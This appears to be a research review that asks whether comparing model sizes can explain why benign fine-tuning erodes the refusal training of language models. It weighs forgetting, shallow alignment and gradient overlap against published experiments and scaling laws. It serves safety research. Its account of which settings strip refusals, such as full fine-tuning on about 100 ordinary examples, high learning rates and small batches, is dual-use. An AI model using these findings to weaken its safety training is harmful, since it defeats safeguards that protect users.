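# Model size as a test of why fine-tuning erodes safety training

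## What is safety erosion, and why look to model size to explain it?

Safety erosion occurs when a language model refuses fewer harmful requests after further training. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta train their chat models to refuse requests for things like malware or help with fraud. Customers then often train the finished model on their own examples so that it handles medical questions better or writes in a house style. The model tends to become better at the new job but also more likely to help with malware. This can happen even in benign fine-tuning, where the new examples contain nothing harmful and the customer intends no harm.

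Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning erodes safety training. There are three competing explanations, and most experiments at a single model size fit more than one of them. Comparing model sizes is a promising way to tell them apart, because developers often release a model in several sizes and the explanations do not all imply the same thing about erosion in larger models.

### How a model learns to refuse, and what fine-tuning changes

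A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of one. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but has no particular habit of refusing requests. If someone asks it how to forge a prescription, it may simply answer.

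The model learns to refuse in the next stage, post-training. The developer trains it on requests paired with good answers, and for a harmful request the good answer is a refusal. Often people then compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

Then the user takes over. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it at home. For a closed model, the user uploads a file of example conversations, and the provider does the training and hosts the result, an arrangement that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, describe under the name fine-tuning-as-a-service. The mathematics is the same either way. With prompts x and desired answers y, training looks for weights θ that make this loss small:

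L(θ) = − Σ log p(y | x; θ)

The loss is high when the model gives the desired answers a low probability. Its gradient, ∇L(θ), records for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The training program then repeats the process with the next batch of examples. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the user's examples. If refusal depends on some of the weights that move, it changes too, and the loss has no term that measures this change.

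Many users choose LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose scaled product is added to W: W′ = W + (α/r)BA. The rank r is small, often between 8 and 64, so there are far fewer numbers to train. The choice between LoRA and training all the weights makes a large difference to how much safety a model loses.

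### How researchers measure the loss

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR, a slightly misleading name where nobody is attacking anything. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define it over a set H of harmful test requests:

ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ 1[the judge rates the answer to x unsafe], summed over every x in H

The bracket equals one for an unsafe answer and zero otherwise, so an ASR of 20% means that one in five harmful requests received an unsafe answer. The judge is usually another language model.

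Older work often reports a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 instead. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave GPT-4 the developer's usage policy, the request, the answer and a rubric, and had it grade the answer, with 5 the most harmful. They report the average score and a harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers graded 5. That rate is stricter than most versions of ASR because it doesn't count answers graded 4, so the two are not directly comparable.

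All of these numbers depend on the judge. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't" and found that the counter had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which inflated one model's ASR several-fold. A badly damaged model can also look dangerous when it is mostly useless. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore picks the most harmful result only among models that have lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

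### The experiment that started the question

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They trained both on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, after removing the safety-related questions. They made a single pass over the data and used Meta's recommended settings for Llama. The number of passes was the only setting they could choose for GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. They then tested each model on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses.

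| Model | Data | Harmfulness score, before → after | Harmfulness rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |

For Llama trained on Alpaca, that means the number of fully harmful answers rose from 1 to 53 out of 330. The starting values differ between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation). Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training on each dataset, so the prompt cannot explain the rise.

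The damage was partial. When the same team trained on 100 openly harmful examples, the harmfulness rate rose higher, to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, while extra passes over the data did not reliably do so. The damage was also greater for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

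The table doesn't support any conclusion about size, because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two models came from different companies with different safety training.

### Does it still happen?

Both of those models are now outdated. The effect persists, though the newer evidence comes from open models that are small compared with those the leading companies sell.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the Alpaca and Dolly training on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, with five random seeds for each combination. Harmfulness rose substantially every time. As a control, they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. It lost far less safety, so the act of fine-tuning does not by itself explain the loss. Guo and colleagues found a much larger increase in harmfulness with much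 less data. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left both models below 5%.

Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, shows the pattern too. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it on 5,000 Dolly examples, and its score on an automatic safety scale fell from about 5 to below 1. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a rise in harmful responses after Dolly training in Qwen2.5 models as large as 32 billion parameters. The effect also appears in audio models. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three audio models from 2025 on harmless spoken questions. With randomly chosen recordings, the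 share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-Omni answered rose from 0.2% to between 5% and 12%. Kimi-Audio became slightly safer after training on half the recordings but far less safe after training on three quarters of them.

So this is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. Paramkusham trained three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial data with a form of LoRA, and among the models with safety training the ASR rose by only about 3 percentage points on average. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in both directions. Its Qwen3-4B model gave harmful answers to 27% of unsafe prompts before fine-tuning, 8% after training on school mathematics, and apparently 49% after training on multiple-choice science questions. The last figure is unreliable because models trained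 on those questions often replied to unsafe prompts with a single letter, and the judge flagged many of those letters as unsafe.

### Three explanations

**Catastrophic forgetting** can occur when a network learns a new task, because the training changes weights that an old skill relied on. On this view, refusal is one such skill. The user's data contain no harmful requests and no refusals, so nothing in the training corrects the weights when they drift from the values that produced refusals. Qi and colleagues suggested this as a possible cause in 2023. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adopts the explanation outright and treats safety erosion as a problem for the established methods of preventing forgetting.

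**Shallow alignment.** In this explanation, the weakness exists before the user fine-tunes the model. Safety training mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, so that the model responds to a harmful request with "I'm sorry" instead of "Sure, here is". Because later tokens depend on earlier ones, an answer that opens with an apology naturally continues as a refusal, while one that opens with agreement continues much as it would have without safety training. Fine-tuning therefore needs to shift only the opening tokens to erode safety, and training on examples in which every answer begins helpfully will do that.

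**Gradient overlap.** The third account concerns the direction in which the weights move. Let g_b be the gradient on a benign example and g_h the gradient on an example in which the model complies with a harmful request. To a first approximation, a step on the benign example changes the loss on the harmful one by

−η (g_b · g_h)

If the product g_b · g_h is positive, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more probable. Guo and colleagues call this family of explanations gradient conflict, since the same step works against the refusal. In a variant from *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), the overlap can be close to zero at first, but the curvature of the loss then bends the path of training towards the directions on which safety depends.

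These accounts can all be true of the same model. Shallow safety training might be why refusal is so easy to forget, and overlapping gradients might be how it gets forgotten. Forgetting requires only that fine-tuning move the weights that mattered for refusal, in any direction, while gradient overlap implies that fine-tuning tends to move them in a harmful one. The question is therefore how much each contributes, and whether those shares change as models grow.

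### What a trend across sizes can settle

Suppose that a family of models loses less and less refusal as its members get larger. Whether this favours forgetting over gradient overlap depends on what each would have led one to expect beforehand. In terms of probability, the trend multiplies the odds between two explanations by

P(trend | forgetting) / P(trend | overlap)

A trend with model size helps us choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. The usual argument for forgetting holds that larger networks keep old skills better, so we would expect larger models to lose less safety during fine-tuning. Shallow alignment by itself gives no reason to expect this, because a larger model's safety training can be just as shallow.

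The comparison also has to isolate the effect of size, which is difficult. Qi and colleagues got different results from the same model when they changed the learning rate and batch size. Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift the share of unsafe requests that one fine-tuned model fulfilled from 73% to 82%. A modest difference between a small and a large model, with one run each, could easily be noise or a side effect of the settings.

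Model size usually means the number of parameters, but it can also mean width, the length of the vectors that a model passes from one layer to the next. The two can vary separately because a developer can also add parameters by stacking more layers. The amount of pretraining text is a third quantity. TinyLlama, one of the models in Paramkusham's study, has 1.1 billion parameters but was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens, more than 2,700 for each parameter. If safety erosion depended on how long a model had trained before it was taught to refuse, ranking models by parameters would put TinyLlama in the wrong place.

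Most studies of benign fine-tuning were not designed to separate the possible explanations for safety erosion. Guo and colleagues, for instance, tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and leave open whether safety training is as fragile in much larger ones.

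## Why would a larger model forget less?

A larger model might forget less because training on a new task may disturb its old skills less, and because it may have more unused room for new information. Researchers developed both arguments for ordinary skills, such as recognising digits or predicting English text, and neither depends on anything specific to refusal.

### How one training step damages an old skill

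Suppose a model has already learned an old task, which could be refusing harmful requests, and a user starts training it on a new one. Let L_old and L_new be the losses on the two tasks, and g_old and g_new their gradients at the current weights θ. One step on the new task moves the weights to θ − ηg_new. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives the effect on the old task:

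ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + (η²/2) g_newᵀ H_old g_new

H_old is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slope of the old loss changes as the weights move. The dot product in the first term is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and the term then lowers the old loss. When they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the term raises the old loss. When they are perpendicular (orthogonal), the product is zero. The second term raises the old loss wherever that loss curves upwards, as it does around a minimum.

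Fine-tuning erodes safety training here when the product is negative, because the second gradient comes from the refusal. The sign is positive for gradient overlap, where the second gradient comes from a harmful answer.

Take a model with only two weights, u and v, and an old loss of 2u² + ½v². At u = 0.1 and v = 0.2 the old loss is 0.04 and its gradient is (0.4, 0.2). The learning rate is 0.1. Here is what one step does for three possible new tasks whose gradients all have the same length:

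| g_new | g_old · g_new | First term | Curvature term | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | −0.6 | +0.060 | +0.085 | +0.145 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | +0.040 | +0.040 |
| (2, 1) | +1.0 | −0.100 | +0.085 | −0.015 |

In the top row, the step takes the weights to (0.3, 0.1), where the old loss is 0.185, more than four times its starting value. The orthogonal gradient in the middle row raises the old loss much less, but still raises it because the loss curves upwards along the path.

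The curvature term matters most for a model that has learned the old task thoroughly, because such a model is near a minimum of the old loss, where g_old and therefore the first term are close to zero. If the example starts at (0, 0), a step with gradient (2, 1) raises the old loss by 0.085. A second identical step raises it by another 0.255, because the weights have now left the minimum and the two gradients oppose each other. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move as well as in what direction.

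Some evidence suggests that the first term matters in language models. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports that a model is most prone to forget examples whose gradients have strongly negative similarity to those of the new data.

### Wider networks and orthogonal gradients

The dot product should shrink with model size partly because random directions tend to be closer to orthogonal in higher dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. For two random directions in n dimensions, its typical size is 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.001 for a million. But gradients aren't random. Two tasks that use the same features of the input will change the same weights however many there are, so researchers have to measure the angles.

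Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, did this for small image classifiers. One benchmark used pictures of handwritten digits, rotated by a further 22.5 degrees for each of five tasks. The other split 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks of five classes. The networks trained on each task for five passes, without access to data from earlier tasks. The team tuned the training settings separately for each network and measured forgetting as the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

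On the digits, widening a two-layer network from 32 to 2,048 units cut average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. On the photographs, making a ten-layer network eight times wider cut it from 37.3 to 29.4 points. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so they didn't forget less because they had learned less.

The team then took the gradient at the end of each task and plotted the angle between the first task's gradient and the later ones. In the wider networks the angle stayed closer to 90 degrees on both benchmarks. This fits the interference argument but doesn't test it directly, because the one-step formula applies to two gradients at the same weights, and these came from the ends of different tasks. The wider networks also had sparser gradients, with more entries near zero, and their weights stayed closer to the solution of the first task. Any of these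 differences could account for the reduced forgetting, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

Adding layers did not help. Of two photograph networks with roughly 1.6 million parameters each, the ten-layer one forgot 33.8 points and the thinner 28-layer one forgot 37.1. If that carried over to language models, parameter count would be a poor guide to forgetting, since developers usually add width and depth together. But the effect of depth is disputed. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2025) derives that more depth should reduce interference in very wide networks that use one output layer for all tasks.

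The clearest numbers for language models come from Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of an invented task, comparing pairs of tokens according to a hidden order. All but the smallest model had 16 layers, so the extra parameters were mostly width. In the runs where they measured gradients, the training data included 100 examples of the task every 100 batches, with only ordinary text in between. The larger models retained more of what they had learned about the task between these sets of examples.

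In the neurons most involved in the task, the gradient from ordinary text was also closer on average to perpendicular to the task's own gradient in the larger model. The mean cosine between the two was 0.10 ± 0.09 (roughly 84 degrees) at 20 million parameters and 0.00008 ± 0.02 (roughly 90 degrees) at 1 billion.

By the formula above, a positive cosine would help the task on that step. Huang and colleagues interpret the small model's figure as random collisions, because its gradients varied widely from batch to batch and ordinary text kept moving neurons that the task needed. They also measured a selected group of neurons during pretraining, not fine-tuning. Still, benign fine-tuning closely resembles the gap between two batches of task examples, except that no new batch of refusals follows.

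### Room for new information

Interference concerns the path that training takes, while a separate argument concerns how much a model can store. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) starts from earlier estimates that a modern language model stores about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. A model that has already used most of that capacity has to overwrite something to learn anything new.

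How full a model is depends on its size and the amount of pretraining text. Developers who want the best model for a fixed training budget use about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, while those who want a small model that is cheap to run use far more, up to 60,000. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has 0.1 to 0.2 bits of storage for each pretraining token, and one trained on 17,000 has about a thousandth of that.

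Marek and colleagues tested the idea with English and Spanish. They pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and compared it with one pretrained on only 20 per parameter. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To protect the old skill, they used replay, which mixes material from earlier training into the new training. The replayed material was text each model had generated before fine-tuning, and a penalty discouraged the model from changing its predictions on that text. The penalty was the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

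The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could not. A weaker penalty let it learn more Spanish but made it forget more English, while a stronger penalty preserved more English but limited how much Spanish it learned.

One objection is that a model trained for longer has learned more English and so has more to lose. A further comparison addresses this with models of different sizes, all pretrained to the same loss and then trained on Spanish towards the same target loss. The larger models forgot less. Under a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target even after 100 passes over the data.

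This comparison is better evidence for an effect of size, but it does not isolate size completely. A larger model reaches a given loss after training on less text, so the larger models also had fewer tokens per parameter. This is compatible with the capacity argument, in which more parameters and fewer tokens per parameter both leave spare capacity, but the comparison cannot show that parameter count alone reduced forgetting.

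Larger models also forgot less at equal pretraining loss when the team pretrained on educational web pages and fine-tuned on mathematics, with and without replay. Replay removed most of the forgetting and made a bigger difference than size did. A lower fine-tuning learning rate also reduced forgetting but required more steps. People often fine-tune larger models at lower learning rates, so someone comparing sizes could mistake the effect of the learning rate for an effect of size.

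Most of these models had 46 million parameters or fewer, so applying their results to models hundreds of times larger means extrapolating. Fitted scaling laws and studies of instruction-tuned models provide a way to check the extrapolation.

The capacity argument also explains some cases of safety erosion poorly. Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with only 100 benign examples. A generous estimate of 100 tokens per answer and 10 bits of new information per token gives a total of 100,000 bits, and the model can store at least 16 billion. Even if it were full, it would need to overwrite less than a hundred-thousandth of its contents to make room. If forgetting caused the loss of refusals, the cause must have been interference with the weights behind refusal, not a shortage of space.

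### When width stops helping

Early experiments on width did not consistently support the interference argument. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) varied the width of three kinds of image network over a roughly tenfold range of parameter counts. The wider networks performed better on each task, but width made little difference to how much they forgot.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, retested the kind of network that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used for photographs. Wider networks forgot less when trained for only a few passes, but this benefit disappeared when each task was trained to convergence. They attributed the apparent benefit mainly to under-trained wide networks having learned less in the first place. This can't explain the earlier result, in which wider networks learned each task better.

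*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) offers a more convincing reconciliation, based on a distinction between two ways a network can learn.

In the **lazy regime**, the weights barely move from their starting values θ₀, and the network's output f behaves almost like a linear function of the change:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Training a very wide network under standard settings tends to leave its features, meaning its internal responses to an input, nearly fixed and to change only how the network combines them. This happens because many weights can each move a tiny amount and together change the output a lot. An old skill then survives fairly well, since the features it relies on are still there.

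In the **feature-learning regime**, also called the rich regime, training changes the network's internal responses. This usually improves performance on the current task, but training on a new task can change features that an old task needed, and extra width does not prevent this.

Graldi and colleagues controlled the regime with a single number, γ₀, which sets how strongly a network's features change during training. Values near 0 give lazy learning, and a value of 1 gives full feature learning. They trained image networks of several widths on five tasks in sequence. They measured forgetting as a share of a task's peak accuracy, because otherwise a network that had learned little could appear to forget little.

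Forgetting stayed low up to a γ₀ of roughly 0.1 and then rose steeply. Wider networks forgot less only below that transition. The result also helps explain the earlier disagreement. When Graldi and colleagues repeated the experiment of Wenger and colleagues, longer training changed the features more and reduced the advantage of width.

One finding from Graldi and colleagues suggests that width could still reduce forgetting when a language model is fine-tuned. When each task contained 40 image classes instead of two, the features learned on the first task were useful for the later ones, so later training hardly changed them. Width then reduced forgetting again, even in networks with strong feature learning. They call this the pretraining effect. A language model trained on trillions of tokens and then fine-tuned on a few thousand user examples is in a similar position.

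More direct evidence is mixed. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) examined 14 language tasks and found that lazy dynamics could often describe fine-tuning when the task was phrased as a natural prompt. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) shows that fine-tuning stays close to the linear approximation if a penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖² keeps the weights near their pretrained values, but this isn't guaranteed without the penalty. So the same model could be lazy when the learning rate is low and training is short, but lose that behavior, and the benefit of size, when the learning rate is higher or training is longer.

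### If refusal is a skill like any other

If fine-tuning erodes safety only because the model forgets, and refusal behaves like the skills in these experiments, then larger models should lose less of it. Testing this requires models with similar safety training, each fine-tuned on the same user data enough to learn the new task equally well. The advantage of size should be clearest when fine-tuning changes the model's features little. It could vanish with a high learning rate or many passes over the data, so finding no effect of size under those settings would be only weak evidence against forgetting.

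If forgetting is the cause, models with more pretraining tokens per parameter should also lose more of their safety training. This effect is hard to separate from that of size in released model families. If a developer trains a 1-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text, the smaller one is trained on eight times as many tokens per parameter. We would then expect it to lose more safety both because it is smaller and because of that higher ratio, and ranking the models by size can't separate the two effects. A better test would be to take copies of one model saved at different points in pretraining, give each the same safety training, and then fine-tune them.

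Refusal should also decline along with other skills that the user's data don't exercise, though not necessarily by the same amount. Each skill has its own gradient and curvature, so a training step can damage some skills more than others. Shan and colleagues find that forgetting is worst when two tasks rely on the same features but apply different rules to them. Refusal may be unusually vulnerable to this, because harmless and harmful requests can look much alike but call for opposite answers.

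Training settings that make a model forget more should generally weaken both refusal and other skills, and replaying old material should protect the skills that material covers. If refusal collapses while the model's general knowledge and other unpractised abilities hold steady, ordinary forgetting is unlikely to be the whole cause.

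## Do larger language models forget less in practice?

Larger models usually forget less, at least when forgetting means losing general knowledge. But the benefit depends on how researchers measure forgetting, and poorly chosen fine-tuning settings can easily outweigh it. One early study found that larger language models forgot more.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

Later work on language models often starts from a study of image classifiers, *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022). Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer pretrained two kinds of network on about 14 million labelled images. They then trained each network to distinguish five kinds of small picture, such as airplanes and cats, and then five others, such as dogs and trucks. The vision transformers had 5.7 to 86.7 million parameters, and the ResNets, an older design, had 14.0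 to 62.6 million.

A network can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new, so a fair comparison has to account for how well each network learned the new task. Ramasesh and colleagues trained each network on the new task at several learning rates and tested it on both tasks at many points during training. From these tests, they found the best accuracy each network could reach on the new task at any given accuracy on the old one. The smallest transformer lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the old task while learning the new one, and the largest lost less than half a percent.

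Larger ResNets forgot less if they had been pretrained, but ResNets trained from scratch forgot about as much at every size. The pretrained ResNets were also better at the old task to begin with, so the team stopped training them on it early, at the accuracy the networks trained from scratch had reached. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and the larger ones forgot least.

The image experiments use a training order similar to that of a chat model, which learns to refuse after pretraining and before the user fine-tunes it. In this respect they are closer to safety erosion than most studies of language models, which measure the loss of knowledge from pretraining. However, even the largest network had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the team's experiments with language models were preliminary.

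One result seems to conflict with the capacity argument. Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting in every image network they tested, while Marek and colleagues found that a small language model forgot more after longer pretraining. The image networks may have had spare capacity. The teams also tested memory of different things, a skill learned after pretraining in the image networks and knowledge from pretraining in the language model.

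### A formula for forgetting

The most precise estimate for language models comes from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters. In 1,500 runs, they fine-tuned these models on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and computer code, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens per run. In most runs, they also mixed in a little pretraining text as replay.

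For each run they took the model at the point where it predicted unseen text of the new kind best. They then measured its loss on ordinary pretraining text, L_pt, and found that one formula fitted the results well:

L_pt = L⁰_pt + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

- **L⁰_pt** is the loss on pretraining text before fine-tuning. Everything after it is the rise in loss, which is the measure of forgetting.
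- **D** is the number of different fine-tuning tokens available. The exponent β is positive, so more fine-tuning text means more forgetting. With more text, the model trains for longer before it reaches its best point, and drifts further from where it started.
- **N** is the number of parameters. It is in the denominator, so larger models forget less, and the exponent α sets how quickly forgetting falls.
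- **p** is the share of pretraining text in the mix, and **B** sets how much protection it gives.
- **A** scales the main term for each kind of text, and **E** is a remainder that does not depend on size.

The constants differ between kinds of text. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten multiplies the main term by 10^−α. This reduces the term to 18% of its former value for scientific papers from arXiv (α = 0.74) and to 48% for OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages (α = 0.32).

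E does not shrink at all. This matters more as models grow, as the fitted constants for 30 million tokens of arXiv text without replay show:

| Parameters | Main term | E | Total rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 12.7 billion (extrapolated) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

By 1.27 billion parameters, E accounts for more than half of the rise. Bethune and colleagues trace E to the learning rate. Pretraining ends at a very low rate, which helps the model settle, and fine-tuning undoes some of that benefit by raising the rate again. They argue that this would happen even if the fine-tuning data were all pretraining text. E therefore comes mostly from restarting training and has little to do with the new material.

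Replay can substitute for size. For arXiv text, B is 544, so mixing in 1% pretraining text makes 1 + Bp equal to 6.44. This reduces the main term to about a quarter, as making the model 6.44 times larger would. But ten times more arXiv fine-tuning text roughly doubles the main term, so someone who fine-tunes a larger model on a larger dataset will see less benefit from size than the exponent α alone suggests.

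These experiments also address a limitation of the evidence from Marek and colleagues, whose larger models had fewer pretraining tokens per parameter. Bethune and colleagues gave every model roughly 100 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones still forgot less. But the larger models also saw more pretraining text in total, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count either.

The learning rate is another possible confound. Bethune and colleagues set the fine-tuning rate to one thirtieth of each model's peak pretraining rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. The larger models were therefore fine-tuned at a lower rate, which by itself tends to reduce forgetting. But Marek and colleagues also found that a lower pretraining rate increases later forgetting, so the net effect is unclear.

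In one of its own tests, the team fitted the formula to the three smaller models alone, which all had the same learning rate, and used it to predict the results for the two larger ones. The average error was 0.83%, so the change of learning rate probably didn't create the trend. But this is a percentage of the whole loss, not of the rise. If the loss is around 3, an error of 0.83% is about 0.025, half the main term for the 1.27-billion-parameter model in the table. The formula therefore predicts the loss after fine-tuning very well, but predicts the part due to forgetting less accurately.

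Model size and data have the same effects in machine translation. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned models on some language pairs and tested them on others. Qwen2.5 forgot less at 7 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion, and a specialised translation model forgot less at 615 million than at 175 million. When they fine-tuned on samples from a single dataset, forgetting was slight at 12,000 sentences per language pair and severe at 1.2 million.

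LoRA had no clear advantage over full fine-tuning in these experiments. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that LoRA preserved nearly all refusals, though they used only 100 examples.

### Why one study found the reverse

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported that forgetting worsened as model size increased from 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, an open model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, on five tasks in a row, starting with simplifying text and ending with writing headlines. They used the same learning rate for every size and tested general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension after each task.

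Their measure of forgetting is the fall in a score as a share of the starting score, averaged over the five stages:

FG = average of (starting score − current score) / starting score

The general-knowledge test, MMLU, consists of questions with four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. This makes a large difference to how the results look:

| BLOOMZ model | MMLU score, before → after | Reported forgetting (FG) | Points above chance, before → after |
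|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5% | 2.2 → −1.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7% | 3.7 → −0.5 |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6% | 5.0 → −0.7 |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4% | 8.1 → 0.6 |

All four models ended up scoring close to chance. The largest fell furthest because it had started highest, while the smallest had started barely above chance and had little room to fall. Luo and colleagues also suggest this explanation. The scores can't show which model would have kept more knowledge under milder training, since none of them had much left to compare.

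Reading comprehension is more informative because every model finished above chance. These questions also have four options, so chance is 25%. The 1.1-billion-parameter model fell from 36.8% to 27.3%, and the 7.1-billion-parameter model fell from 48.8% to 33.1%. The larger model lost more percentage points (15.7 against 9.5) but a smaller share of its original margin above chance (66% against 81%).

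For comparing models of different sizes, the share of the original score lost is usually more useful than the number of points lost. A model that can answer more questions has more answers to lose, and the drop in points partly reflects that. Refusal rates could have the same problem if the larger model refuses more harmful requests before fine-tuning.

### Counting lost answers one by one

An average score can also hide forgetting, because newly correct answers cancel out newly wrong ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing each model's answer to the same question before and after training. It covers almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public tests.

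They counted the share of questions that went from right to wrong, F, and subtracted the share that luck would explain. If a model guesses among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, then for every k − 1 wrong guesses there should be one lucky one. With an accuracy of a_before and then a_after, the corrected figure is

F_true = F − [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] · (1 − a_after)

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose that a model gets 70% of four-option questions right both before and after training, but 12% of the questions have gone from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. The average shows no change. Lucky guesses account for 10% of the answers before training, and 30% of those should turn out wrong the next time, which gives 3%. True forgetting is therefore 9% of all questions. Without its lucky guesses the model knew 60% of the answers at the start, so it has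 lost 15% of what it knew.

Three series from the Qwen2.5 family allow a comparison across sizes. In each cell below, the first number is the corrected share of all questions that the model forgot. The number in brackets is that figure divided by the share of answers it knew beforehand.

| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 8.5% (17%) | 8.2% (14%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.7% (9%) |
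| Reasoning training on little data | – | 7.7% (12%) | 5.3% (7%) | 3.9% (5%) |
| Further pretraining on code | 6.8% (13%) | 7.6% (13%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.4% (9%) |

Larger models forgot less during instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, and during reasoning training on little data. During further pretraining on code, the raw amount of forgetting rose with size up to 14 billion parameters and then fell. But the larger models had more knowledge to begin with, and the share they lost decreased with size.

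Some results differ from the pattern in the totals. In instruction tuning, losses on a group of tests covering miscellaneous facts, counting and simple reading were 6.8% at 3 billion parameters and 23.4% at 14 billion. The table also covers released models, whose developers chose the data and settings for each size, so it is not a controlled experiment.

Larger instruction-tuned models did not consistently forget less after reasoning training on a lot of data. Forgetting ranged from 1.3% in one 32-billion-parameter model to 28.8% in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of OpenThinker forgot 12.6% and 8.4%. Harmon and colleagues found that no single factor, including model size, amount of data and starting model, explained the differences.

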